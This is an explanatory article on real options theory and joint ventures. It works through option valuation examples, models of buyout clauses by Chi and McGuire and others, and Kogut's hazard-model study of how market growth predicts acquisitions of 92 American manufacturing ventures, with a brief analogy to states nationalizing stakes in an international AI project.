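# Joint ventures as real options to acquire, expand or exit

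## The basic ideas of options, joint ventures and nationalization

A joint venture is a business that two or more parents run together, each owning a share of its equity. The parents are usually companies, though a government or a state-owned firm can be one. Many ventures do not last, and they often end when one partner buys the other out. Díez and Spearot, two economists who model why multinational firms use joint ventures, count this instability among the ventures' more notable features.

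Kogut (1991), in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire*, argued that firms form joint ventures because a partial stake gives them the option to buy the whole venture later if the market grows. If so, states might join an international artificial-intelligence project for a similar reason, to have the option of nationalizing any part of it within their reach.

### Calls and puts

An option is a right, but not an obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price, called the exercise price. A call option is a right to buy, and a put option is a right to sell. Using an option is called exercising it. Most options on shares also have an expiry date. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, distinguished "American" options, which the holder may exercise at any time up to that date, from "European" options, which the holder may exercise only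 on that date.

Näslund (1997), in *Award ceremony speech*, gave this example of an option when he presented that year's Nobel prize in economics. A Swedish company must pay 10 million dollars for a machine in six months, and the dollar may rise in the meantime, so the company buys a call on dollars. If the dollar rises, the company exercises the call and pays the old rate. If the dollar falls, the company lets the call lapse and buys cheaper dollars in the market.

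If the underlying asset is worth V at expiry and the exercise price is K, a call pays max(V − K, 0) and a put pays max(K − V, 0). Neither payoff can fall below zero, so the most a holder can lose is the price of the option.

### What makes an option real

Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, define an option as a right, but not an obligation, to take some specified future action at a specified cost. The action can be buying a share or a currency, but it can also be building a plant, developing a patent or buying a partner's half of a business. Options of the second kind are called real options, which are rights, created by an earlier investment, to make a later business decision such as expanding or leaving.

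Suppose a project costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 150 or 50, with equal chance. A firm that commits now earns 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 50 − 100 = 0 on average. Suppose instead that the firm can pay 10 today for the right to decide once the outcome is clear, still at a cost of 100. It will then invest only if the project is worth 150, for a gain of 50. Ignoring interest for now, the firm earns 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15 on average by buying this right.

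If the spread is wider, so that the project will be worth either 190 or 10, its average value is still 100 and committing now still earns 0, but the right to decide later earns 0.5 × 90 − 10 = 35. If the spread is narrower, at 110 or 90, the same right loses money, since 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5. More uncertainty makes the right more valuable because the holder gains more if the project does well but loses no more if it does badly.

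The value of the right depends on the holder getting news and acting on it. A firm that would invest whatever it learned has wasted the 10 it paid for the right. Less reliable news also makes the right worth less. If the firm has only a forecast that is correct three times in four, the project is worth 125 on average after a good forecast, and the firm's expected gain from the right is 0.5 × 25 − 10 = 2.5. If the forecast is correct seven times in ten, the expected gain is zero.

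Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that a sequence of investments is not by itself a real option. They are concerned with firms whose own exploration keeps changing their choices, which makes it hard to act on bad news. A team whose first market disappoints can usually propose a second one, and if nobody has defined failure in advance, the firm keeps funding the team. The more this happens, the less the "option" differs from continuing along a path set by earlier spending.

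Trigeorgis and Reuer also warn against calling every possibility an option. A company that dabbles in many small projects may have many possibilities but no options, because it has no better claim on later opportunities than an outsider has. By the same test, a partner's stake in a joint venture is an option on the rest only if it lets the partner buy when others could not, or on better terms.

### Waiting, expanding and abandoning

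The right in the example above is an option to wait. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example in which waiting is better even though investing at once would be profitable. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory is worth $1,100 now. Building it at once yields a profit of $300, so under the standard textbook rule the firm should build.

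But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650 and cost $800. Half of that $850 gain, discounted by a year, is $386. Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year's sales. If the factory costs less than about $642, the firm should build immediately, because the lost sales outweigh the benefit of being protected against a fall in price.

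Pindyck's result holds only if the firm can delay and the investment is hard to reverse. His example of an investment that is hard to reverse is a steel plant. It can make only steel, and when demand for steel falls, no other steel company will pay much for it. If the firm could get its $800 back at any time, it would lose nothing by building today. There is some evidence that uncertainty makes real firms hold back investment. *Real Options*, a review of the field by Li, James and colleagues (2007), reports a study of Italian manufacturers by Guiso and Parigi. In that study, a rise in uncertainty from the average to the 95th percentile cut planned investment by 15.3 percent, at a given level of demand.

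To get an option to expand, by contrast, a firm has to spend something now. Suppose that in the earlier example of the project that costs 100, only a firm that builds the first plant can build an identical second one, also for 100, after the results are in. The first plant is worth 0 on average, and the option to build the second adds 0.5 × 50 = 25. A firm might sensibly build a first plant that loses money on average, if the loss is smaller than the value of the option.

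The option to abandon is a put. If the owner can always resell the plant for 80, the loss in the bad case is 20 instead of 50, and the right to sell adds 0.5 × (80 − 50) = 15 to the expected value. Plants that suit many uses resell for more than specialized ones, so their abandonment options are worth more.

Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, puts prices on all of these for a single oil project. It costs $104 million, has a present value of $100 million and will be worth $180 million or $60 million in a year. A company that had to commit at once would lose $4 million. His results, taking one option at a time, are:

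| Right held by the company | What it resembles | Value added ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year before investing | Call on the project | 29.07 |
| Expand output by half for a further $40 million | Call on extra capacity | 18.5 |
| Move the assets to another use, worth $72 million in the bad year | Put on the project | 6.67 |

The simple averages above weight the good and bad years equally. For these figures, Trigeorgis gives the good year a weight of 0.4, although both years are equally likely. He does this because an option is riskier than the project beneath it, so the project's discount rate of 20 percent does not fit. He instead finds the probability of a good year at which oil, at $20 a barrel now and $36 or $12 next year, would earn on average only the safe interest rate of 8 percent. That probability is (1.08 × 20 − 12) / (36 − 12) = 0.4, and using it lets him discount everything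 at the safe rate. For the option to wait, the cost grows with interest to $112.32 million and the gain in the good year is $67.68 million, so the option is worth 0.4 × 67.68 / 1.08 = $25.07 million. Committing at once would lose $4 million, so waiting is better by $29.07 million.

A firm cannot add the values of these options together, because their benefits often overlap. The options to wait and to expand can even conflict, since the first is a reason to stay out of an uncertain market and the second is a reason to enter early. A joint venture is a compromise in which the firm enters with a partial stake and postpones the rest of the commitment.

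### From share options to joint ventures

People traded options for centuries without an accepted way to price them. The obstacle, as Näslund told his audience, was deciding what premium to charge for risk. Black and Scholes found that the answer was none at all. In their illustration a share costs $15, an option on it costs $5, and the option's price moves by half as much as the share's. An investor who buys one share and sells two options has gains and losses that cancel for small movements in the price. If the investor keeps adjusting the proportions, the position carries no risk, so it must earn the safe rate of interest, and only one option price makes that true. For a European call that price is

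w = x N(d₁) − c e^(−rT) N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(x/c) + (r + v²/2)T] / (v√T) and d₂ = d₁ − v√T. Here x is the share price, c the exercise price, r the interest rate, T the time left and v² the variance of the share's return, which measures how widely it swings. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The share's expected return appears nowhere in the formula. The variance does, and a higher variance always makes the option worth more, just as the wider spread did for the project.

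The derivation assumes a share that investors can trade continuously and without cost, which they can't do with a half-share in a chemical plant. Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that many real options have no market, no clear expiry date and no fixed price, and that a rival may use up the opportunity first. Much of the work on joint ventures therefore uses the theory to predict what makes a purchase more or less likely, rather than to calculate a price.

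Myers (1976) extended the idea of options from shares to business assets in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, a working paper about debt that became a journal article in 1977. He divided a firm's value between the assets it already has and its opportunities to invest later. Since the firm may decline those opportunities, Myers treated each as a call option whose exercise price is the future investment. He named them "real options" and described them as "opportunities to purchase real assets on possibly favorable terms". He also noted that valuable real options exist only where markets are imperfect, because perfect competition would leave no favorable terms.

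Myers used the idea to explain why firms do not borrow more. In his explanation, too, the holder of an option does not act on good news. If the project costs 100 and turns out to be worth 150, but the firm owes its creditors 60, shareholders who put up the 100 would keep only 90 after paying the debt. They therefore refuse to invest, and the gain of 50 is lost.

Kogut applied the idea of real options to joint ventures in 1991. He argued that a firm buys an option when it forms a venture and exercises it when it acquires the venture, and he looked for evidence of this in the histories of 92 manufacturing ventures.

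### How ventures end

In a buyout, one partner buys the other's share and the venture becomes an ordinary subsidiary. The partners may instead sell the business to an outsider, or dissolve it by closing it and dividing what is left. Only the buyout fits Kogut's call option. But a buyout alone is weak evidence that the firm treated the venture as an option, since the firm may have bought without planning to, because its partner ran short of cash. A sale to an outsider looks more like an option to abandon, with the sale price as the salvage value.

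Some joint venture contracts give a partner an explicit option to buy the other's stake. The clause normally sets who may buy, when, and at what price or by what formula. Tong and Li (2013) studied such call clauses in international joint ventures. Without such a clause, the option is implicit and rests on the partner's position. A partner who knows the business from inside, and may be able to block a sale to anyone else, is the obvious buyer but has to bargain over the price.

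A written option can be worth much more than an implicit one. Suppose the project from before is a partner's share, which will be worth 150 or 50, and the firm pays 10 for its position in the venture. With a written right to buy at 100, the position is worth 15, as before. Without that right, a seller who sees that the share is worth 150 asks for 150, so the buyer gains nothing from the purchase and has lost the 10 it paid. If they split the difference at 125, the position is worth 0.5 × 25 − 10 = 2.5, minus any bargaining costs. An implicit option may still be worth a good deal when the share is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

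### Nationalization and compensation

In a nationalization, a government takes ownership of a business or its assets, with or without compensating the former owners. The government may take every share, a controlling stake, or only the physical plant. Disputes over compensation are largely about whether to base it on what the owners originally spent, the value in the company's books, the market price, or the profits the owners could have expected.

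Whether a government gains financially from nationalization depends on how compensation is measured. Suppose investors spent 100 on a plant that is now worth 150. The government gains 50 if it repays what they spent, but nothing if it pays the market price. If the plant were worth only 50, the government could leave it with its owners. The power to take an asset within reach is therefore an option to expropriate, with the payoff of a call option. No seller agreed to this option, and no contract fixed its exercise price. The government sets the compensation itself, within whatever limits courts, treaties and its need for future investors impose. The exercise price includes lawsuits, sanctions and lost investment as well as the compensation.

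In practice, the boundary between nationalization and an ordinary purchase is blurred. A government can negotiate a price with a company's owners for months or years, but both sides know that it could nationalize the company by legislation instead, and the price they agree on will reflect this.

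## When a buyout option creates value and when it only shifts it

A partner that expects to sell its share of a venture cheaply will ask for something in return before signing, or refuse to join. So if firms form ventures for the chance to buy them later, as Kogut argued, the other side must have a reason to agree. Chi and McGuire (1996), in *Collaborative Ventures and Value of Learning*, looked for that reason with a simple model of a multinational entering a foreign market with a local firm.

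### Buying, staying or selling

The model has two stages. At stage one the partners invest a total of I without knowing what the venture will be worth. By stage two they have learned its value V, which is either high or low. One partner, with a share α, holds both a call on the other's share and a put on its own. It takes the largest of three payoffs:

max[V − (1 − α)aI, αV, αbI].

If a partner buys, it owns the whole venture but pays for the other partner's share. If it stays, it keeps its fraction of V, and if it sells, it receives the sale price. The numbers a and b set the two prices as multiples of the original investment, so when a is 1 the buyer repays what its partner put in. Chi and McGuire also let a and b include the side effects of the partners' separation. For example, a multinational that still needs the local firm's help has a higher a, because it loses that help when the local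 firm leaves.

Let P be the full cost of buying the partner's share. Buying leaves the holder with V − P and staying leaves it with αV, so the buyer's gain is

(1 − α)V − P.

The firm already owns α of the venture, so it should buy only if the rest is worth more to it than P.

Suppose two firms each own half of a venture that costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability. As before, we ignore interest. One firm has the option to buy the other's half for 50 once the value is known. If the venture is worth 150, the firm buys and gains 0.5 × 150 − 50 = 25. If the venture is worth 50, the other half is worth only 25, so the firm does not buy. The option is therefore worth 12.5 on average.

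At the same price per share, a call is worth more to a firm that starts with less of the venture, and a put is worth more to a firm that starts with more:

| Holder's initial share | Average value of the call | Average value of the put | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 50 percent | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 90 percent | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25 |

A firm with a small share and a call has little money at risk if the venture fails, and can still buy the rest at the price already agreed if it succeeds. Chi and McGuire therefore expected the holder of a call to bargain for a smaller initial stake in exchange for other concessions. Tong and Li found something close to this in international ventures, where a call right and a larger initial stake served as substitutes. But the stake shouldn't be too small, because partners often contribute things that are hard to measure,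 such as training or local contacts, and a firm that owns very little of the venture has little reason to contribute them.

### Why the partners' valuations must be able to differ

In the example with equal shares, the holder's gain of 12.5 comes entirely from its partner. The partner receives 50 for a half worth 75 when the venture is worth 150, and keeps a half worth 25 when the venture is worth 50. It invested 50 and gets back 37.5 on average, a loss of 12.5. The holder could compensate its partner for the 12.5 at the start, probably through a concession elsewhere in the contract, but then neither would gain from the option.

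Negotiating the price later creates no value either, because partners who agree on what a half share of the venture is worth will trade only at that value. The one exception Chi and McGuire allow is when one partner is more averse to risk than the other, or perceives more of it, because the option may then be worth more to that partner than it costs the other to provide.

Now suppose the venture can be worth either 150 or 50 to each partner, independently of its value to the other, and the partner who values it more buys the other's half.

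| Value of the whole to A | Value of the whole to B | Result | Joint value without a sale | Joint value with a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | No sale | 150 | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | No sale | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 50 | A buys | 100 | 150 |
| 50 | 150 | B buys | 100 | 150 |
| Average | | | 100 | 125 |

When the valuations differ, any price between 25 and 75 for the half stake suits both partners. At 50, the buyer gains 0.5 × 150 − 50 = 25, and the seller also gains 25, because it receives 50 for something worth 25 to it. The valuations differ half the time, so each partner gains 12.5 on average, and the average joint gain is 25. A different price in that range would divide the gain differently without changing its size.

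In the model, the option therefore creates value for the two partners together if and only if their valuations may diverge. Even a one-in-ten chance of divergence would add 5 to the joint value in this example. But uncertainty that affects both partners in the same way adds nothing. If the venture might be worth either 200 to both or nothing to both, the call would be worth more to its holder than before, and it would cost the other partner exactly that much more.

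Partners can come to value a venture differently because it turns out to fit better with one partner's other business. Chi and McGuire give the example of Taligent, which IBM and Apple formed to develop an operating system for their next personal computers, and which Hewlett-Packard later joined. The technology Taligent developed suited IBM's better, and the venture became part of IBM.

Market growth, which was central to Kogut's argument, can trigger a buyout because it makes the difference between the partners' capabilities matter more. *A Dynamic Model of the Choice of Mode for Exploiting Complementary Capabilities* (Chi and Seth, 2009) models demand as mv − kp, where m is the size of the market, p is the price of the product, k measures how strongly a higher price reduces demand, and v is the average of the partners' capabilities, weighted by their shares. Suppose that k is 1 and each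 unit costs 2 to make. At the most profitable price, profit is (mv − 2)²/4. If the partners' capabilities are 6 and 4 and they own half each, v is 5, and a buyout by the more capable partner would raise it to 6. The buyout raises profit from 16 to 25 when m is 2, and from 81 to 121 when m is 4. If changing the ownership costs 20, the buyout is worthwhile only in the larger market.

A joint venture is not always better than going alone, even when valuations can diverge. In the example, a firm that could run the project equally well by itself would expect to earn nothing alone and 12.5 as a half-owner. But if the two possible values were 175 and 75, it would expect to earn 25 either way. If the values were higher still, it should keep the whole project.

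A written call usually creates some value and shifts some. Suppose only A has the right to buy at 50 in the table's four cases. If both partners value the venture at 150, A buys and gains 25 at B's expense. If only A values it at 150, A buys and each partner gains 25. Over the four cases, A gains 12.5 on average and B breaks even. The partners could jointly gain another 12.5 on average if they negotiated a sale to B in the case where only B values the venture highly.

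A low option price can even transfer the venture to the partner who values it less. If the venture is worth 120 to A and 180 to B, A gains 10 by buying B's half for 50, but B loses 40, so together they lose 30. B can prevent this by paying A not to exercise the option. The same can happen when a buyer can dictate the price, as a government sometimes can.

### Which partner should hold the option

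If either partner is equally likely to be the one who values the venture more, they have no reason to give the option to one of them. They can instead agree on a rule that treats them alike, such as a "shotgun" clause, under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Suppose each knows what the venture is worth to the other, and a half is worth 75 to A and 25 to B. If A names the price, it will name slightly more than 25, and B will sell. If B names the price, it will name slightly less than 75, and A will buy. A gets the venture in both cases, but the partner who names the price takes nearly all the gain.

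Partners have more reason to specify who holds the option when they differ from the start. Chi (2000), in *Option to acquire or divest a joint venture*, modeled such options both with a price set in the contract and with a price negotiated later. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, Chi found that the partner who is more uncertain about the assets' value should hold the option. This applies to both calls and puts, regardless of which partner turns out to be the higher bidder.

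Suppose a local firm already knows that each half of a venture is worth 50 to it, while a multinational will later learn whether a half is worth 75 or 25 to it. If the multinational has the right to buy the local firm's half at 50, it gains 25 when a half is worth 75, and the local firm loses nothing because it receives what its half is worth to it. If the multinational has the right to sell its own half to the local firm at 50, it gains 25 when a half is worth 25, again at no cost to the local firm. The same rights would be worthless to the local firm, since it would never gain by buying or selling at 50.

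Chi and McGuire also expected legal protection of technology to affect which partner holds the call. Where patents and contracts protect technology poorly, they expected a multinational to want the call so that it can take full control if its partner starts to misuse what it has learned. Where protection is strong, they thought the partners were more likely to be using the venture to transfer technology to the local firm, which would benefit from holding the call because it could find out how good the technology is before buying. They knew of no good objective measure of legal protection with which to test this. Tong and Li found that the call more often goes to the firm whose business complements the venture more and which has more experience of international ventures. If complementarity makes a firm value the venture more, that firm has more to gain from buying.

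### Setting the price early or late

Chi and McGuire explain that partners may fix a price when they sign the contract, even though they know least about the venture then, because bargaining power may shift later. Once a local firm has learned to run the multinational's production process, it needs the multinational less and can hold out for better terms. The multinational can foresee this and will want to settle the price while the local firm still depends on it. If neither partner expects such a shift, they do better to wait and negotiate when the need arises.

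Chi and McGuire also predicted that partners would include a call option more often when the product is new to the market or when they have never worked together, because in both situations they have a lot to learn. However, Cuypers and Martin (2010), in *What Makes and What Does Not Make a Real Option*, dispute that uncertainty about a partner works like uncertainty about the market.

A call option can also help a buyer that cannot judge what it is buying. A firm that sells production know-how understands the quality of that know-how better than the buyer does, and the buyer cannot easily check how hard the seller is trying to train staff. If the seller starts with a large share of the venture, it earns mostly from the venture's profits until the buyer exercises the call. The seller therefore has a reason to teach well, and the buyer can walk away if the teaching is poor.

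A buyer who has learned enough from the venture can leave without paying, or threaten to leave unless the seller accepts a lower price. Chi and McGuire therefore thought a buyout option would work best for physical assets, which a departing partner cannot take as easily as know-how.

An early price can also lead a firm to act at the wrong time. Banerjee, Güçbilmez and Pawlina (2014), in *Optimal Exercise of Jointly Held Real Options*, studied two firms that share an option to invest in a project, one of which decides when to invest. The project's value V moves up and down at random, and the firms must together invest I. As with Pindyck's factory, they should not invest as soon as V exceeds the cost. They should wait until V reaches kI, where k = β/(β − 1). If V has no upward or downward trend,

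β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of V. With an interest rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, β and k are both 2. If the investment is 100, the firms should wait until the project is worth 200.

If one firm chooses the timing and the two bargain over the proceeds afterwards, that firm will choose 200. Its bargaining power does not affect this choice, because it does best when the joint gain is largest, whatever its share.

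But suppose the firms agree in advance that the deciding firm will own the whole project and pay its partner 70 when they invest. Each still puts in 50. The project now costs the deciding firm 120, so it waits until V reaches 240, and the delay reduces the project's combined value to the two firms. A mix of shares and cash can correct this. If the deciding firm takes 60 percent of the project and pays its partner 10, it spends 60 in total for 60 percent of the value, and it again invests at 200. This may still fail if the deciding firm can divert some of the project's value to itself.

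### How a fixed price can blunt effort

Few contracts contain explicit options. Li and colleagues report several reasons Seth and Chi gave in 2005 for leaving them out. The partners may not know at the start which of them will value the venture more, so they may give the option to the wrong one. They will also know more about the right price later, so it is easier to negotiate then. And if they set the wrong price at the start, one of them may stop working for the venture.

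Suppose the venture is worth 150, and B could spend 10 on improvements that would raise this to 180. As a half-owner, B would gain 15 from the improvements, so it makes them. But if A has a call on B's half at 50 and is going to use it, B will get 50 whatever it does. B therefore doesn't make the improvements, and the partners together forgo a net gain of 20. B may stop contributing long before the sale, as soon as it sees that its half is worth more than the exercise price.

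A put with a high exercise price weakens the holder's incentive to protect the venture's value. Suppose a venture is worth 90 and will fall to 50 unless partner A, which owns half, spends 10. Without a put, A would spend the 10 because it would save 20 on its half. If A can sell its half for 50 regardless, it has no reason to spend the 10, and the partners together lose 30, which is the 40 fall in value less the 10 not spent.

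Chemla, Habib and Ljungqvist (2002), in *An Analysis of Shareholder Agreements*, view option clauses more favorably, because the clauses they study typically set the price at "fair" value rather than at a sum agreed years before. If B's improvements raise the fair value of its half from 75 to 90, B receives the extra 15 when it sells. Without a clause, the partners would have to renegotiate whenever their shares needed to change. The result would depend on their bargaining power, and a partner who expected to do badly would invest less from the start.

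A fair-value price also removes much of the transfer from one partner to the other. The option holder no longer profits from a rise in value that both partners see, and gains only if the share is worth more to it than the appraised price. The option can still create value, as long as the partners can agree on an appraiser.

### When know-how leaks to a partner

Chemla and colleagues explain why a firm may be tempted to use its partner's technology outside their joint venture. Suppose a firm that owns half the venture can earn 20 by using the venture's know-how in a competing business, which would cost the venture 30. The firm bears only 15 of that cost, so it goes ahead, and the partners together lose 10. A sole owner would bear the full 30, so it would not compete. A buyout can therefore create value by ending the conflict, although a partner that has sold its share may still use what it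 knows to compete.

Chi and McGuire distinguish between know-how that a firm loses simply by entering the venture and know-how that it can still protect by ending it. They subtract the expected cost of the unavoidable loss, c, from the venture's value at the start. They then add a term y to the payoffs from buying and selling, for the benefit or cost of parting:

max[V − (1 − α)aI + y, αV, αbI + y].

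If parting stops a damaging leak, y is positive. If it cuts the firm off from help it still needs, y is negative.

Suppose the half-owner with a call at 50 and no put will learn that y is either 40 or −40, with equal chance and independently of whether the venture is worth 150 or 50. The firm's expected gain rises from 12.5 to 20, even though y averages zero. If the venture does well but the firm still needs its partner, it can put off buying. If the venture does badly but the partner is misusing the technology, the firm can buy the poor business to stop the misuse. An unavoidable loss of 20 at the start would cancel the entire expected gain.

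The firm therefore does best if it can learn how its partner behaves before revealing much. Chi and McGuire suggest that much of what managers call "trust building" in new ventures is this kind of learning. The chance to learn gives a firm a reason to start with a limited exchange of technology and share more as it finds out how the partner behaves.

What the partners learn from each other also affects who will value the venture more. Chi and Seth argue that if the faster learner can earn more from the assets, it can pay more for them, and the slower learner can share in the gain by selling. They disagree with an older literature on "learning races", which treated this learning as a contest that the slower learner loses.

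But the prospect of a later sale can also tempt the partners to spend money on improving their bargaining positions. Suppose they expect a joint gain of 25 from the sale, and each can spend 8 to move the expected price by 10 in its favor. Each does better by spending, whatever the other does. If both spend, the expected price stays the same and their joint gain falls from 25 to 9.

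## Kogut's study of 92 American manufacturing ventures

Kogut published his argument five years before Chi and McGuire's model, and he asked when a partner buys, which the two stages of their model leave open. He predicted a buyout soon after the market grew more than the partners had expected. Because this prediction is about timing, he could test it by comparing acquisition dates with industry statistics.

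### Why growth should lead to a buyout

A partial stake lets a firm enter a market early and decide later whether to invest the rest of the money. If it waits to enter and the market grows quickly, it may have no plant, no staff who know the business and nobody willing to sell to it.

Kogut saw the option in a partner's "economic opportunities to expand and grow in the future", not in a legal clause on acquisition rights. Iriyama (2009) examines Kogut's argument in the dissertation *Real Options in Sequential Stock Acquisitions* and cites a count by Reuer and Tong in which only about 1 percent of international joint ventures had an explicit option clause.

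Growth matters because the venture has to add capacity to serve a bigger market, and the partners must agree on who will pay for it. They then have to renegotiate an agreement they could otherwise have left alone.

Suppose A and B each own half of a plant that is worth 100 to either of them, and demand jumps. A second production line would cost 60. It would add 100 to the value of the business for A, but only 40 for B, which has less use for the extra output. If they split the cost, B would pay 30 for a half share worth 20 to it, so B refuses. If A buys B's half and builds the line alone, A has a business worth 200, minus the 60 for the line and the price it paid B. A's half was worth 50 before, so A gains at any price below 90, and B gains at any price above 50. At a price of 70, each gains 20. Both partners saw the same rise in demand, but the need for new capital made their valuations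 diverge.

In *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, an article in Chief Executive, Kogut wrote that ideally one partner buys the promising venture and the other leaves with a capital gain. Iriyama gives the example of Wal-Mart, which in 1997 bought the rest of its Mexican venture from the local retailer Cifra as business conditions in Mexico improved. Cifra's shareholders received a large premium.

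It is less obvious why the buyer should hurry. Iriyama writes the condition for buying as

S − C(S, σ) > P,

where S is the value of what the buyer would get, P is the price, and C is the value of keeping the option open, which depends on S and on the remaining uncertainty σ. Suppose B's half is worth 75 to A, and A can buy it for 50 either now or in a year. Buying now gains 25. If the half will be worth 95 or 55 next year, with equal chance, waiting also gains 25 on average, because A would buy in both cases. If it will be worth 115 or 35, A would buy only in the good case, and waiting gains 32.5. So if the price is fixed and A loses nothing by delay, A has no reason to buy early.

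In practice, delay often reduces the gain from a buyout because a rival may serve the new demand first. If a rival built a plant during that year, the second production line might add only 70 for A instead of 100, and the joint gain from the buyout would fall from 40 to 10. A prompt purchase makes sense when the venture has to expand quickly or lose the growth.

The partners face no such decision when the market shrinks, since they need no new capacity. Kogut argued that they need not close or sell the venture either, as long as it is cheap to run, because the market may recover. Suppose a plant would fetch 40 if the partners closed it today. If they run it for another year at a loss of 5, it is equally likely to be worth 90 or 10, and in the bad case they can still close it and collect the 40. Keeping it is worth (90 + 40)/2 − 5 = 60, which is more than 40, so they keep it. They would close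 it now only if the year's loss were above 25.

Iriyama objects that this covers a partner with an option to buy (a call) but not one that also has an option to sell (a put). In most ventures either partner can try to buy or sell, and a partner that has lost confidence in the market may sell to one that has not. In 2005, for example, DaimlerChrysler bought Mitsubishi Motors' remaining stake in their Japanese truck venture when the truck business in Japan and the rest of Asia was increasingly stagnant. Such buyouts make Kogut's prediction harder to confirm because the data then include purchases that follow bad news as well as good.

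### The ventures and the market signals

The 92 ventures were all manufacturing businesses in the United States. Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, had earlier combined questionnaire and industry data to study what makes ventures last. Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury (2001), in *Joint venture instability*, report that about half of the 92 ventures in that earlier study had ended by their sixth year. If the rate had been constant, about 11 percent of the surviving ventures would have ended each year.

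Kogut separated ventures that ended in acquisition from those that ended in dissolution. In *Chief Executive* he explained that a dissolution can reflect either a failed business or a fundamental conflict between the partners. He thought an acquisition has less to do with failure or conflict and suggests that a buyer values the venture more highly than its present owners do. He acknowledged that the buyer could be an outsider, and any such sales among the acquisitions make the test less precise.

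Kogut measured the state of the market by the whole industry's shipments of the product. The venture's own profits would have been a less reliable guide, because partners can take money out of a venture through royalties or the prices they charge it. Chief Executive warns that a venture's finances can then look very different to each partner. A partner that plans to buy the venture might even prefer its profits to look poor for a while, but it cannot easily distort the shipments of an entire industry. However, industry shipments would not show that a venture was losing customers while its industry boomed.

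Kogut compared two signals from these shipments, the growth from one year to the next and the departure from the long-run trend. They can give quite different pictures of the same market, as in these invented cases:

| Industry | Last year's shipments | This year's shipments | This year's trend level | Yearly growth | Departure from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows steadily | 100 | 110 | 110 | 10 percent | None |
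| Usually flat, now rising | 100 | 105 | 100 | 5 percent | 5 percent above |
| Recovering from a slump | 80 | 92 | 100 | 15 percent | 8 percent below |

The recovering industry has the fastest yearly growth but is still doing worse than its history would suggest. On Kogut's theory, only the second industry gives a reason to buy, because an option gains value when news is better than the forecast. The partners in the first industry knew about its steady growth when they signed, and their plans and shares already allowed for it.

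However, the trend is only a stand-in for that forecast. Some managers may have formed a venture because they expected growth well above the trend. That growth would count as a surprise in the data even though they had foreseen it.

Firms outside the venture can also see industry shipments. If a partner has an advantage when shipments rise, it must come from being in a better position to buy rather than from seeing the figures first.

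### Measuring the chance of an acquisition

Kogut estimated a hazard, which is the chance that a venture ends at a given age if it has lasted until then. Simply comparing acquired ventures with the others would be misleading, because some of the others were formed recently and have had little time to end.

To find the hazard in the third year, Chief Executive explains, one starts with all 92 ventures and removes those that ended in the first two years and those still running but not yet three years old. The rest are "at risk", and the hazard is the share of them that end during the third year. If 8 had ended and 14 were too young, for example, 70 would be at risk, and 7 endings during the third year would make the hazard 10 percent.

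To see what raises or lowers the hazard, Kogut used the type of model most common in medical research, where it serves to estimate how smoking affects the chance of cancer, for instance. The standard version is

h(t) = h₀(t) e^(βx).

Here h(t) is the hazard of an acquisition at age t, h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at that age, x is the market signal, and β measures how strongly the signal affects the hazard. If β is zero, the signal has no effect. If β is 0.7, a one-unit rise in the signal roughly doubles the hazard, since e^0.7 is about 2. The model can include other influences in the same way, such as how the partners divide the equity or the number of competitors in the industry.

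The researcher can estimate β without knowing the baseline. Suppose three ventures of the same age are at risk, only one of them is in a market with unexpected growth, and a partner buys that one. If growth has no effect, that venture had a one in three chance of being the one bought. If growth doubles the hazard, its chance was 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or one in two. Because a single purchase is little evidence, the method repeats this comparison at every purchase and finds the β that makes the whole sequence most probable.

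The same method works for dissolutions. In an analysis of acquisitions, a venture that dissolves leaves the group still at risk of being acquired on that date. This avoids bias only if the dissolved ventures would otherwise have been about as likely as the others to find a buyer.

### Growth and shortfall

Kogut found that unexpected growth in the product market made an acquisition more likely, but unexpected shortfalls in shipments did not make dissolution more or less likely. He concluded that this asymmetry strongly supports the view that joint ventures are options to expand.

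The asymmetry matters because acquisitions in good markets would, on their own, be weak evidence that firms treat ventures as options. Almost any theory of business predicts that firms will want to own more of something that is doing well. If ventures were ordinary investments, which firms keep while they are profitable and drop when they are not, a bad market should end them as readily as a good one does. A firm that holds an option can instead wait through a bad market and act when conditions are good.

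The study found an effect for growth but none for shortfalls, and the growth result is stronger because a sample of 92 ventures can easily miss a real effect. If 20 of the ventures had dissolved, the estimate of β would have a standard error of roughly 1/√20, or 0.22, with the signal measured in standard deviations. The estimate would then be statistically significant by the usual test only if it showed that a shortfall of one standard deviation raised the chance of dissolution by at least about 55 percent. The study would probably miss a real effect of 30 percent.

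A researcher who finds one effect significant and another insignificant still has to test the difference between them to establish an asymmetry. Suppose the estimated effect of growth on acquisitions is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2, and the estimated effect of shortfalls on dissolutions is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.25. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.32 if the estimates are independent, so the two effects could easily be equal.

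Ventures may also dissolve for reasons that have little to do with either the market or options. According to Chief Executive, a primary factor in dissolution was whether the partners had other business agreements with each other. Partners with several joint interests are less willing to break up one venture, because the quarrel could damage the others. If most dissolutions come from quarrels, a fall in shipments might not predict them even if nobody in the industry thinks of a venture as an option. The absence of dissolutions in weak markets therefore can't establish that partners were deliberately holding on in the hope of a recovery, as the option reading requires.

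### Shake-outs and short-sighted managers

Acquisitions might also cluster for reasons unrelated to exercising an option, such as an industry shake-out, in which weaker firms leave and a few survivors take over their plants. This is plausible because Kogut reports in Chief Executive that acquisitions were more likely in industries with few competitors, as well as in those with unexpected growth.

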